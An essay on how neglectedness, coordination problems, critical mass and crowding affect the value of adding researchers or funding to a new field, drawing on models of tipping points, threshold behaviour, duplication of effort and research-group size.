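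On this curve, a donor should switch to the less crowded cause once the gift reaches about 75 units. On the logistic curve in the table, the switch comes only at 140 units, so a donor with 90 should still choose the crowded cause. Knowing that returns are S-shaped and exactly how much each cause has received is therefore not enough to choose between them.

A commenter on *A cause can be too neglected* proposed that the framework account for the size of the gift. Neglectedness would then be the percentage increase in resources from a gift of a given size, instead of from one extra person or dollar. Tractability would be low for a gift that covered only part of the setup cost and higher for one that went well beyond it. The commenter added that a funder who spreads money across many new causes may not get far past the setup costs in any of them.

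A small donor committed to the neglected cause can enter a donor lottery, in which people pool their money and one of them, drawn at random, decides where all of it goes. Nine units given directly to the neglected cause would solve 0.025 of the problem. A one-in-ten chance of directing 90 units there would solve 0.049 on average, assuming the other donors would have given to something else. But nine units given directly to the crowded cause would solve 0.058, so the lottery makes sense here only for someone who has ruled that cause out. Someone choosing a career can't pool working years like this, so the figures for one extra unit are usually the relevant ones.

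### Whether low tractability covers the problem

Defenders of the importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework reply that it already allows for this, because setup costs appear as low tractability. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*, an October 2025 essay, uses the chain rule to show that the framework works for a returns curve of any shape.

In the example, a 1% increase in effort solves about 0.02% of the problem in the neglected cause and 0.32% in the crowded one. The crowded cause is therefore 16 times as tractable but a fifth as neglected, which makes it just over three times as good.

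This reply is true by definition, but it means neglectedness is no longer an independent guide. To find that one cause is 16 times as tractable as the other, a donor has to know the shape of the curve and where each cause sits on it. A donor who knows both can calculate the marginal return directly. *Against neglectedness* says that one could just as well multiply and divide by an unrelated number, such as the number of dragons in Westeros. Oesterheld objects that factors defined in this way are no longer a heuristic, and that people probably don't use them like that.

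According to Oesterheld, people usually judge neglectedness by how much less the rest of society cares about a problem than they do, or by how many people and how much money are already devoted to it. Both are fairly easy to measure, but they matter only as signs of whether more resources would lead to promising work. Estimating that from either measure requires knowing the scale and shape of the returns curve.

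People rarely know the exact curve, so *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* defends the framework by arguing that choosing the best option at the current margin, helped by intuition, is usually the best they can do. 80,000 Hours replied to Oesterheld's essay that its criticisms probably narrow the gap between AI safety and climate change without reversing the order, and that 80,000 Hours' overall judgement already allowed for them. That reply is reasonable if the judgement rests on direct evidence about what new people achieve, but less reassuring if the tractability estimate itself assumes diminishing returns.

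*Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* removes neglectedness from the multiplication. It defines tractability as the share of a problem solved per extra dollar, and uses the amount already spent only to locate a cause on its tractability curve. The essay draws that curve sloping downwards, and suggests that AI risk may have offered the highest marginal return of any cause in 2013, before increased funding lowered it. By contrast, MacAskill's remark in 2020 implies that earlier spending had made further work on AI more productive. In 2021, a commenter on *A cause can be too neglected* placed AI research at the far left of the curve, arguing that nobody was yet building anything like a dangerous AI and that papers only informed more papers.

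## The view that a new field is a coordination problem

Colleagues can make a field more attractive even if their work doesn't make later work easier. Besancenot and Dogguy (2011) note in *Paradigm Shift* that a larger field offers a bigger audience, more possible co-authors, more places to publish and easier access to funding. Someone deciding whether to enter a new field therefore has to guess how many others will enter. If everyone expects few others to enter, the expectation is self-fulfilling because everyone stays out.

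### A field with two places to settle

Suppose 100 researchers can each get a reward of 1 in an established field, counting salary, recognition and job prospects together. In a new field with n people, each gets n/20. With fewer than 20 people, the reward is smaller in the new field than in the old one, so its members leave and nobody replaces them. With more than 20, the reward is larger, so the new field grows until all 100 have joined and each gets 5.

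The field has two stable equilibria (sizes at which nobody wants to change their choice), at 0 and 100 people. The tipping point between them is 20. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the possibility of multiple equilibria was Schelling's main finding about models of this kind. *Critical Mass and Network Evolution in Telecommunications* (Economides and Himmelberg, 1994) uses "critical mass" for the smallest network that can sustain itself in equilibrium, which here is also 20.

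A field of 5 pays 0.25 and dissolves. Now suppose a funder offers everyone in it a fellowship worth 0.8.

| People in the field | Earnings without the fellowship | Earnings with it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| 25 | 1.25 | 2.05 |

The fellowship lowers the tipping point from 20 to 4, so the field of 5 grows. Once the field passes 20, the funder can stop paying and nobody has a reason to leave. If the funder stops at 15, each member earns 0.75 and the field dissolves.

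If the field grows by five people a year, the funder pays for 5, 10, 15 and then 20 people before the field passes the tipping point, at a total cost of 40 units. Topping up each person's earnings to just over 1 would cost only about 12.5 units, because the top-up shrinks as the field grows. The cheapest option is a guarantee, believed by everyone, that anyone who enters will earn slightly more than 1. All 100 people can then safely enter, and once they have, the funder has no shortfall to cover.

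### Expectations and knowledge

A promise can't remove setup work in this way. If a field needs an instrument that takes 50 years of work, somebody has to do that work, however many people are expected to join. In the coordination model there is nothing to build, and the fellowship helps by changing what people expect. The two cases also differ when an attempt fails. Researchers who built half an instrument before giving up have saved their successors some work, but a field that grew to 15 people and dissolved may leave the next entrants no better off.

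Researchers can even face this problem in a field where returns to knowledge diminish from the start. Bramoullé and Saint-Paul (2006), in *Research Cycles*, assume that each paper in a field has less intrinsic value than the one before, but that authors also want later papers to cite theirs. The reward for a paper is

reward = ω − β ln(n_now / n_start) + θ ln(n_next / n_now)

Here ω is the field's initial potential, and the three n's are the number of papers when the field began, now and in the next period. Each past doubling of the number of papers has lowered the reward by 0.69β, and an expected doubling in the next period raises it by 0.69θ. If authors care enough about citations, a field with falling returns can still attract them, provided they expect others to follow. Bramoullé and Saint-Paul found that more than one future can then be consistent with everyone's expectations, and that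 a stronger desire for citations can lead people to start new fields more often, since founders also hope for followers.

One way to tell a coordination problem from a setup cost is to ask researchers whether they would enter a field if they knew 50 others were about to. Those held back only by the lack of other researchers would say yes. If the researchers say they still wouldn't know what to work on, as MacAskill's acquaintances did about war between great powers, the field probably needs groundwork first.

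There are two equilibria only if researchers have the same information. In *Fear of novelty*, Besancenot and Vranceanu (2015) suppose instead that each scholar has a slightly different impression of how promising a new idea is. Their model then has only one equilibrium, in which scholars adopt the idea if it looks promising enough. Good ideas can still fail, and the model produces long periods in which scholars don't adopt new ideas, broken by sudden large changes.

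A good field could fail because researchers don't know how many others will join. Suppose only 30 people could enter the field in the example. If they all did, each would earn 1.5. But a researcher who thinks any number of the other 29 is equally likely to enter expects to earn about 0.78 and stays out. With 100 potential entrants, the same reasoning gives about 2.5 and the researcher enters. So this uncertainty mostly harms fields whose tipping point is more than half the number of potential entrants. Even then, a small subsidy may be enough. With 30 potential entrants, a fellowship of 0.25 would raise the researcher's expected earnings to just over 1.

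### When people need different numbers of colleagues

Researchers also differ in how many others must join a field before they will. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. The main example is like the earlier one of ten researchers, but has 100 potential rioters, one at each threshold from 0 to 99. All 100 riot, but if someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, only one does.

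Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or less, and r(t) the share who have joined by time t. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the process stops where F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this to 100 people whose thresholds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 25. As the standard deviation rises, the number of rioters grows slowly to about six. At a standard deviation of about 12.2 it jumps to nearly 100. In terms of research, two groups of potential entrants might both want 25 colleagues on average. With a standard deviation of 12, about four of them enter the field, and with 13 nearly all of them do.

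Chance can have the same effect. Granovetter imagined drawing crowds of 100 at random from a city whose residents' thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%. A crowd has a 37% chance of containing nobody with a threshold of 0%, and a 14% chance of containing exactly one person with a threshold of 0% and nobody with a threshold of 1%. More than half the time, there is at most one rioter, even though the city's thresholds stay the same.

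Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a group does. For a donor, an empty field is therefore weaker evidence of poor prospects than it looks, because many researchers may be willing to enter it once a few others have. But a small push may not usually work. In simulations where friends influenced people more than strangers did, the riot of 100 usually collapsed, most often to a single rioter, while the riot of one rarely grew beyond five or ten. Those thresholds are invented, and Granovetter admitted that there was no obvious sociological explanation for the jump at 12.2.

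### Pledges and focal agendas

Oliver and colleagues studied people who take turns deciding how much to give to a shared project, knowing what others have already given. Where returns diminish (a decelerating production function), early gifts discourage later ones because the next dollar achieves less. The keenest donors tend to give first, and the rest then see little reason to give. A keen donor can avoid this by promising to match what others give. Where returns increase (an accelerating production function), early gifts encourage later ones, but going first may not be worthwhile for anyone.

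Their example of a difficult start is a neighbourhood that needs $100,000 for a legal case to save its school. One homeowner would lose $30,000 if the school closed and has $10,000 to give. On one of their accelerating curves, that gift alone raises the chance of success by 1.56 percentage points, which is worth $468 to the homeowner. But if the gift leads others to contribute the remaining $90,000, the homeowner comes out $20,000 ahead.

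A conditional pledge makes giving less risky. Each person promises a fixed amount, and everyone who has paid gets a refund if anyone misses the deadline. A homeowner giving $10,000 alone would need about $641,000 at stake for the gift to make sense. Under a pledge that raises the full $100,000, they would need more than $10,000 at stake. If the pledge raises only $80,000, the chance of success is 56%, and joining still makes sense for someone with more than $17,857 at stake.

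Researchers could do the same by agreeing to move into a field only if at least 25 of them sign up. In the n/20 example each would then earn at least 1.25, so signing carries no risk if everyone keeps the promise. That is harder to ensure than in the school case, because a fund can refund money but a postdoctoral researcher can't recover two years spent retraining, and few people can commit to a research topic for long. Pledges therefore suit donors better than researchers, although donors could use them to pay for a group of research posts that open only when all of them are funded.

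People who agree to enter a new field may still split across too many agendas. Suppose 60 researchers are ready to work on a new problem and there are five possible research agendas, each of which gives a return of n/20 to each of the n people who choose it. If they divide evenly, each agenda has 12 people and returns 0.6 to each, so all five fail. If they all choose the same agenda, each gets 3. A focal agenda is one that people choose because they expect others to choose it. A well-known workshop or list of open problems might create one, even without funding. The focal agenda need not be the best one. An agenda that returned only n/30 would still give each of the 60 researchers 2 if they all chose it.

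### Settling on a bad approach

Agreeing on a mediocre agenda becomes a drawback when a better one appears. Suppose 25 researchers work on an agenda that gives each of them a return of n/20, where n is the number working on it, so each gets 1.25. A new agenda gives each a return of n/10. They would all get 2.5 if they moved together, but the first to move alone would get 0.1. A researcher benefits from moving only after eight others have moved.

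Brock and Durlauf (1999), in *A formal model of theory choice in science*, worked out when scientists can get stuck in this way. In their model each scientist chooses between two theories, partly on the evidence and partly to conform with colleagues. The average choice m runs from −1, if everyone accepts the worse theory, to 1, if everyone accepts the better one, and it settles where

m = tanh(βh + βJm)

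h measures how much stronger the evidence is for the better theory, J measures the pressure to conform, and β is higher when scientists' private judgements are more alike. There is a single equilibrium if βJ is below 1, and there are two stable equilibria if βJ is above 1 and the theories are close in merit.

Suppose βJ is 1.5, and 55% of scientists would choose the better theory if they ignored one another. The community can settle with either 95% or only 10% accepting it. If it starts at 10% and the evidence slowly improves, acceptance rises gradually to about 21%. By then, about 60% would choose the better theory if they ignored one another, and slightly more evidence makes acceptance jump to about 96%. Conformity therefore delays acceptance of the better theory at first, then speeds it up. Brock and Durlauf add that evidence may accumulate faster for a theory that more people accept,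 which would lengthen the delay.

Diversity of opinion is a remedy. If private judgements varied enough to bring βJ down from 1.5 to 0.9, with the evidence and the pressure to conform unchanged, about 69% would accept the better theory wherever the community started. That is worse than 95% but much better than 10%. A funder who creates a focal agenda should probably keep paying a few people who disagree with it, so that there is something to switch to. Brock and Durlauf treat conformity as separate from scientific judgement, though, and following colleagues is often a sensible way to learn from them. (Herding of that kind belongs to the argument about crowding.)

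Funding can also keep a field on the worse approach. In Besancenot and Dogguy's model, young researchers choose between two approaches once, at the start of their careers, based on their tastes and the rewards. When the approaches are equally productive, either can end up with about 95% of researchers, leaving about 5% for the other, and the tipping point is 50%. The less popular approach keeps its 5% because some people like it enough to accept lower rewards.

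If the new approach gains a large enough advantage, it attracts 99% of researchers. But if funders raise the rewards of the old approach by half, the new one can remain stuck at about 25%. A large enough temporary incentive for the new approach removes the equilibrium in which the old one dominates, and funders can withdraw the incentive once enough researchers work on the new approach. Nobody in the model changes approach in mid-career, so funders have to wait for older researchers to leave.

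### Senior researchers, secure posts and large funders

One objection is that some people in real fields don't need to wait for others. Granovetter expected teachers with tenure to have lower thresholds for joining a strike than those without, because they have less to fear if few others join. Similarly, a professor with a permanent post can work in an empty field without losing their salary. A professor who brings four students adds five people at once, so five such professors would take the field in the n/20 example past its tipping point.

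This is a good objection where senior people want to move. Often they may not, because security makes it easier to enter a new field but also easier to stay in an old one. Brock and Durlauf describe a community where leaders judge theories on merit and followers imitate the leaders, so persuading enough leaders brings everyone else along. They note that this model makes sense only if the leaders have no vested interest in the old theory, which those leaders presumably helped to develop.

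A single large funder can solve the problem more directly. In the school example, a developer who owned 50 of the neighbourhood's 1,000 homes would lose $1 million if the school closed, and so would gain by paying the whole $100,000. Oliver and colleagues thought that such benefactors had limited practical importance. But in a small research field, one foundation may be able to pay for 25 people. If it has offered to do so for years and the field is still empty, a lack of coordination is probably not the main obstacle.

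Fellowships can make an unpromising field look healthy. Suppose earnings in another field rise with its size up to 15 people and then stay at 0.75. With a fellowship of 0.8, it grows past 20 people, as the promising field does, but it collapses when the fellowship ends. The funder can tell the two kinds of field apart by gradually reducing the payments once the field is past the presumed tipping point. Announcing a fixed end date is riskier, because people who expect the money to run out too soon won't enter. Tying the end of the fellowship to the field's size avoids this problem.

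Theory alone can't show how many empty fields have this problem, and neither can the fame of these models. Oliver and Marwell, in *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?*, found that most journal articles citing their work did so gratuitously or took a single point from it. Researchers may also avoid new fields for reasons unrelated to one another's choices. Gross and Bergstrom (2024) argue that because funders and employers can't observe how risky a project is or how hard a scientist works, they have to reward results to encourage effort, which discourages scientists from taking risks. If that is what keeps a field empty, a pledge by 25 colleagues to enter together won't help much, because each of them would still have to explain a failure to an employer.

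## The view that crowding sets in early

Researchers who enter a new field may all choose the same few problems. Crowding is the loss of value per researcher when several people do the same or very similar work. If it sets in while a field is small, the gains from adding researchers will shrink sooner than the S-curve suggests.

Suppose a field has 100 equally valuable problems. Each researcher can solve one, and a second solution to the same problem adds nothing. If N researchers choose at random, without knowing what the others have chosen, each problem has a 0.99^N chance of attracting nobody, so

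expected number of problems solved = 100 × (1 − 0.99^N)

On average, 50 people solve about 40 problems, 100 solve 63 and 200 solve 87. If 100 people all choose among 20 fashionable problems, they solve only 20.

| Researchers | Solved, choosing among 100 | Chance that the next person adds something | Solved, choosing among 20 | Chance that the next person adds something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 90% | 8.0 | 60% |
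| 20 | 18.2 | 82% | 12.8 | 36% |
| 50 | 39.5 | 61% | 18.5 | 8% |
| 100 | 63.4 | 37% | 19.9 | 0.6% |
| 200 | 86.6 | 13% | 20.0 | under 0.1% |

The marginal return falls from the start, even though all the problems are equally hard. How fast it falls depends on the number of researchers per problem considered. With 20 problems to choose from, the 11th researcher already has a 40% chance of repeating somebody's work.

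Suppose that 80 of 100 researchers choose among the 20 fashionable problems and the other 20 researchers choose among the remaining 80 problems. Together they solve about 37 problems. If one person moved from a fashionable problem to an unfashionable one, the field would solve about 0.76 more problems on average. New recruits who chose fashionable problems would add at most 0.33 on average, no matter how many joined.

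Real researchers read one another's papers and ask around, which prevents some duplication. But they also judge problems on similar evidence, so they may pick the same ones more often than they would by chance.

### Stepping on toes

Economists call this loss the "stepping on toes" effect, and the growth models of the economist Charles Jones include a parameter for it. In Jones and Williams (1999), *Too Much of a Good Thing*, the rate at which researchers produce new designs is proportional to

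R^λ × A^φ

where R is current spending on research and A is the stock of existing designs. If λ (lambda) is 1, doubling the spending doubles the output. If λ is 0.5, doubling the spending raises output by only 41%. The other exponent, φ (phi), covers the help that researchers get from earlier ideas and the growing difficulty of finding new ones. Jones and Williams note that duplication can be accidental, as when two people independently discover the same improvement to inkjet printing, or deliberate, as in a patent race.

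In the duplication model, the equivalent of λ is the percentage rise in problems solved when the number of researchers rises by 1%. With 100 problems to choose from, it is about 0.95 for 10 researchers, 0.77 for 50 and 0.31 for 200. A constant λ therefore can't represent how crowding worsens as more researchers join a field.

Because λ applies to people working at the same time, a field loses more if it grows quickly. Suppose λ is 0.5 and earlier ideas neither help nor hinder later work. A hundred people working for one year produce 10 units, while ten people working for ten years produce about 32. The total effort is the same, so a curve of returns against total effort does not show this loss.

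*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) cites a 2020 meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to increasing research inputs, and suggests "stepping on toes", in which researchers duplicate each other's work, as an interpretation. The same pattern could arise if additional money mostly raised researchers' wages, or if later recruits were less able.

Recent experiments with AI agents show duplication directly, even with only three or four workers. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four agents that shared notes while rewriting a piece of software in assembly language. After one agent improved the best version, it and another independently chose the same next step and submitted nearly identical changes two minutes apart. Both noticed, but duplication continued. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three automated laboratories working in parallel reached performance milestones sooner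 than one working alone, but they did some redundant work and cost about three times as much. However, copies of one AI model probably make more similar choices than people would.

### Races in structural biology

Duplication does further harm if it makes researchers rush. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The archive includes objective measures of the quality of each team's work, such as the structure's resolution. Hill and Stein estimated each structure's "potential" by predicting how many citations it would attract from facts that researchers knew beforehand, such as which organism the protein came from.

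Scientists working on structures at the 90th percentile of potential were about 60% more likely to be in a race with another team than those working on structures at the 10th percentile. They also finished about two and a half months sooner, and their structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Quality might be lower for important proteins because they are harder to work on. To check, Hill and Stein looked at structural-genomics groups, which receive public money to cover a wide variety of proteins and care less about publishing first. The quality of these groups' work also fell as a protein's potential rose, but less steeply. The difference suggests that competition accounts for about 0.4 standard deviations of the gap, which is probably a low estimate if these groups also compete a little.

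Hill and Stein also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Those told that a rival team was probably doing very similar work expected to submit a paper after 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that a rival was unlikely. The threat reduced the quality checks they planned by only 3.4%. In a larger survey covering fields such as ecology, optics and social psychology, competition shortened the expected time in every field and reduced planned checks in most.

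Researchers may often be hurrying to beat rivals who don't exist. Even for a project that would go to a medium-impact journal, the structural biologists put the chance of a rival at 57%. In the archive, only about 8% of structures from outside the structural-genomics groups were in races. (The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the survey asked about "very similar" projects and the archive omits work that teams abandoned.)

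Later teams made up about three-quarters of the lost quality, but usually had to start from scratch. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, at $120,000 per structure. The lower figure is more convincing, because the higher one counts every repeated structure, including those that were no better than the original.

### Attention in very large fields

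Even researchers who avoid duplicating one another's work compete for readers. Chu and Evans (2021) argue in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* that this competition can hold back new ideas in two ways. Overloaded readers and reviewers judge a paper by its relation to famous work, which discourages authors from straying far from that work. And if too many new ideas arrive at once, none may get enough attention to spread through the field.

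They tested this on about 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects. When a subject publishes 1,000 papers a year, the ranking of its 50 most-cited papers correlates at about 0.25 with the next year's ranking. At 100,000 papers a year the correlation is 0.74, so the same papers stay at the top.

Chu and Evans also measured how disruptive papers were. A paper counts as disruptive if most of the papers that cite it don't cite the work it built on. The last column of the table shows the share of highly disruptive papers multiplied by the number published.

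| Papers per year in the subject | Disruptive | Highly disruptive (top 5% of all papers) | Implied number of highly disruptive papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

On these figures, larger fields still produce more highly disruptive papers each year. But the first tenfold increase in size roughly quadruples the number, and the next tenfold increase raises it by only two-thirds. This is strong evidence of diminishing returns if disruption is a good measure of progress, but it is not evidence that growth makes a field produce fewer new ideas in total.

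Citations are an uncertain guide to progress. Chu and Evans acknowledge that the same paper has been the most cited in molecular biology since 1982, yet few people would call the field stagnant. Longer reference lists could also make papers look less disruptive, because a later paper is then more likely to cite something on the list.

Fields also get older as they grow, and age might explain the pattern. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans estimate that a tenfold increase in papers raises the year-to-year correlation by 0.09 after controlling for the year, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Size therefore seems to have its own effect, but a much smaller one than the raw comparison between 0.25 and 0.74 suggests.

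### AI tools and popular topics

New tools can draw researchers to the same topics. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million natural-science papers and identified about 311,000 that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But the AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another.

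Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds", in which many people work around a popular topic without engaging with one another's results. They found that AI use was concentrated where data were plentiful. (Machine-learning researchers may crowd in a similar way onto a few benchmarks, the standard tests of a model's performance.)

The narrowing is small, and part of it may come from how Hao and colleagues measured topics. They used a language model to place similar papers close together, and two papers that both use neural networks may look similar even if their subjects differ. The study compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed. Hao and colleagues also say they can't fully establish cause and effect.

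### How competition can spread researchers out

Competition can also push people away from crowded problems. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule and can choose between two methods. Each chemist prefers the more promising method, so nobody tries the other. In one version, the chance that a method succeeds with n people is p × (1 − e^(−kn)), where p is its chance with unlimited effort and k is how quickly it responds to effort. Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed. Out of N chemists, the best number to put on the more promising method is

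n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose p is 0.6 for one method and 0.3 for the other, k is 0.05 and there are 100 chemists. If they all use the better method, they have a 60% chance of success. If 57 use it and 43 use the other, the chance is 83%.

Suppose the chemists care only about getting the credit. With all 100 on the better method, each has about a 0.6% chance of making the discovery, while the first to switch to the other method would have about 1.5%. They keep switching until the chances are equal, with about 72 on the better method and 28 on the other. That gives the community an 81% chance of success, almost as high as with the best division.

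According to *Research Motivations and "The Division of Cognitive Labor"*, Kitcher's credit-seeking scientists do better as a group than scientists who each seek the truth. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) developed this into a defence of the priority rule, which gives credit only to the first discoverer. The rule works well where a second success adds little, which Strevens considers typical of science.

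The protein data offer some support. Scientists raced each other for just over 10% of the highest-potential structures and just under 6% of the lowest-potential ones. If everyone went for the most promising proteins, the gap would probably be larger.

However, the chemists in the example have to know each method's prospects and how many people are using it. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosophers Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg found that slightly weakening two key assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models changes how the scientists behave. A team also has less reason to leave a crowded problem if it expects to keep most of the credit even if it loses the race. Hill and Stein (2023) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish, and Kellogg Insight (2025) reports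 that their papers received 21% fewer citations.

Crowding does not show that a field has too many people. Jones and Williams found that economies typically invest too little in research, even allowing for duplication, mainly because inventors capture only part of the benefit they create. They found overinvestment only when crowding was extremely strong and interest rates were very high.

### When duplicated work is useful

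A second result can show whether to trust the first. Suppose that in the duplication model a solution counts only after at least two people have reached it independently. Fifty researchers then produce about 9 confirmed solutions if they choose among 100 problems, and about 14 if they choose among 20. With 100 researchers, choosing among 100 problems becomes the better option, producing about 26 confirmed solutions compared with 19. A small field that needs its results checked may therefore do better by concentrating on a few problems.

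This works only if the second attempt is a real check. One of the AI agents that made the same change recorded its result as an independent confirmation, but nearly identical code from the same model may contain the same mistakes. Two teams in a hurry may also take the same shortcuts.

Romero (2017) argues in *Novelty vs. Replicability* that the priority rule also systematically discourages replication, and objects that Kitcher's and Strevens's defence of competition makes strong assumptions about whether other scientists can replicate findings. Competition for credit may therefore lead too many scientists to attempt the same discovery at once and too few to check it.

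### Whether young fields are crowded

Some of the harm from crowding seems less likely in a young field. Hill and Stein expect important projects to attract races only where researchers agree on which projects are important and can predict their value. They think this may not apply where researchers are trying to open new lines of inquiry. Early structural biologists also had an informal rule against working on a structure that somebody else was already studying. Such a rule is easier to enforce when most people know one another.

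The citation evidence is also of little use for judging small fields. Chu and Evans give no estimates for fields with fewer than 1,000 papers a year, and they suggest that researchers in small, new fields may explore several directions before settling on a set of central works.

Kitcher's examples even suggest that small communities should put everyone on one method. With the figures used earlier, nobody should try the less promising method until the community has at least 14 chemists. Kitcher also considers S-shaped returns. If each method needs 60 people to reach its full potential, a community of 50 has a 56% chance of success if everyone works on the better method, but 34% if it splits evenly.

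But young fields may instead crowd because newcomers can see few problems to work on. They may learn about the field from the same reading list or the same few supervisors, and choose problems that already have a clear method. Interpretability researchers may have done this with sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a neural network's internal activity into parts that people can understand. Most of a field's researchers can then crowd into a few agendas while others have nobody working on them.

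Groundwork can relieve this kind of crowding. In the duplication model, 50 people who know of only 20 problems solve about 18 of them. If ten of the 50 instead found and described the other 80 problems, the remaining 40 would solve about 33.

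## Whether critical mass can be found in the data

If a research group or field needs a minimum size, something should change as it grows past that size. The physicists Kenna and Berche estimated a critical mass of about 6 people for a group in applied mathematics and 13 in physics. These estimates look like evidence of such a change, but their meaning depends on how they were calculated.

### A model of research groups

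Suppose that each of the N people in a group achieves a on average without help from colleagues. This figure covers ability, but also teaching loads, equipment and the university's prestige. Each pair of colleagues who exchange ideas adds a further b. N people form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so

strength = aN + bN(N − 1)/2

Four people form 6 pairs and eight people form 28, so a group of eight is more than twice as strong as a group of four. Dividing strength by group size N gives quality, the average strength per person, which rises linearly with N.

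When the group grows beyond a certain size, N_c, it is too large for everyone to talk to everyone else. It splits into subgroups, and quality then rises slowly or stops rising. Berche and colleagues compare N_c to the limit of about 150 stable relationships that Robin Dunbar proposed for people in general, although their estimates for academic colleagues are much lower, from about 4 to 49.

Kenna and Berche defined critical mass by asking where one new researcher would most benefit the discipline as a whole. *Statistics of statisticians* applies their model to British groups in statistics and operational research. Quality is scored from 0 to 100, with 100 meaning that assessors judged all of a group's work world-leading. In smaller groups, quality was about 15 + 1.9N, where N is the number of members, and it levelled off at about 51 once a group had 18 or 19 members.

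| Group size before the recruit | Quality | Strength added by the recruit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 28 |
| 6 | 26 | 40 |
| 9 | 32 | 51 |
| 15 | 44 | 74 |
| 25 | 51 | 51 |

A recruit adds 51 to any large group and almost exactly the same to a group of nine, so the critical mass is about nine. A recruit would add less than 51 to a group of six and more than 51 to a group of 15. The critical mass is half of N_c because a recruit to a growing group also improves everyone else's work, which makes the marginal return rise twice as fast as quality.

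In the model, the marginal return within a single group rises steadily from the first member up to N_c, then drops to a lower, constant level. The group therefore has increasing returns up to N_c, and nothing in particular changes when it reaches nine members.

The 2008 Research Assessment Exercise gave these results in other subjects:

| Subject | Groups assessed | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 37 | 2 or fewer |
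| Applied mathematics | 45 | 6.2 ± 0.9 |
| Biology | 51 | 10.4 ± 1.6 |
| Physics | 42 | 12.7 ± 2.4 |
| Chemistry | 31 | 18.1 ± 6.4 |
| Medical sciences | 82 | 20.4 ± 4.0 |
| Computer science | 81 | 5.6, 16.3 or 24.6 |

Kenna and Berche inferred the figure for pure mathematics. Quality rose gently with group size and never levelled off abruptly, so they concluded that even the smallest group, with four members, was already past N_c. This is consistent with pure mathematicians usually working alone or in pairs. In computer science, three different breakpoints fitted the data almost equally well, perhaps because the subject combines several kinds of research with different habits of collaboration.

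### Whether small groups fail

Kenna and Berche describe groups below the critical mass as vulnerable to extinction, but they calculated that mass from the slopes of a line fitted to one year's grades and didn't track which groups closed. The closest they come to evidence of extinction is in chemistry, where the smallest group had ten members and they suggest that smaller ones had already disappeared. Yet applied mathematics and physics each still had a "group" of one person. Small chemistry groups may also have closed because laboratories are expensive, whatever the quality of their research.

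Even as a rule for placing recruits, halving N_c works only if quality stops rising in large groups. In applied mathematics, it continues to rise by about 0.4 points per person. According to the fitted figures in *Statistics of statisticians*, a recruit adds about 38 to a group of six and 56 to a group of 30. A funder would prefer the smaller group only if it had at least about ten members.

The sharp break in the line is also uncertain, because the grades don't show whether a broken line or a smooth curve is right. *Statistics of statisticians* compares the broken line with several smooth curves. In applied mathematics, the broken line explains 74.2% of the variation in quality and a logarithmic curve explains 72.8%, although the broken line has an extra adjustable number to help it fit. In statistics, the figures are 60.3% and 57.9%. Kenna and Berche prefer the broken line because it follows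 from a model of how colleagues interact. If the logarithmic curve for applied mathematics is right instead, a recruit always adds more to a larger group, so there is no critical mass and no reason to favour medium-sized groups.

Quality may also increase size, rather than the other way round, because a strong department wins more money and attracts more applicants. Kenna and Berche accept that this probably happens to some extent, but argue that it can't be the main reason size and quality are linked. If it were, the two would rise together until quality reached its maximum, and in the data quality levels off well before that. However, a department's size also depends on other things, such as how many students it teaches. If these make equally good departments differ greatly in size, quality will level off among large groups even if researchers still have time to talk to more colleagues.

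A university's wealth and reputation could increase both the size and the quality of its research groups. In statistics, Oxford had 24.5 researchers (counting part-timers as fractions) and scored 63, while London Metropolitan had four and scored 19. Adding 20 people to London Metropolitan's group would not necessarily have raised its score to Oxford's. The model includes prestige in a, but the fit treats a as the same on average for groups of every size. Any advantage that large groups get from belonging to richer universities therefore shows up in the fit as an effect of conversations between colleagues.

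Berche and colleagues acknowledge that many studies of citation counts have found no threshold below which groups do poor work. They think expert judgement measures quality better than citations do, and found that two popular citation measures were poor substitutes for expert judgement. But by their own account, the expert grades show no such threshold either. The grades are reasonable evidence that the sixth member of a group tends to add more than the fifth, provided that at least part of the rise in grades with group size comes from collaboration, but they are not evidence that a group of five is too small to do good work.

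### Where scientists settle

The grades also can't show whether people avoid small groups, as they would if joining had a tipping point. *Scale-free growth in regional scientific capacity building explains long-term scientific dominance* (Servedio, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) looks for a minimum number of scientists that a region needs before a field takes off there. The study covers semiconductors, embryonic stem cells and the Internet. It uses the affiliations on papers to find when each researcher first published in each region, such as an American state. The semiconductor data cover about two million researchers in 1,633 regions between 1941 and 2019.

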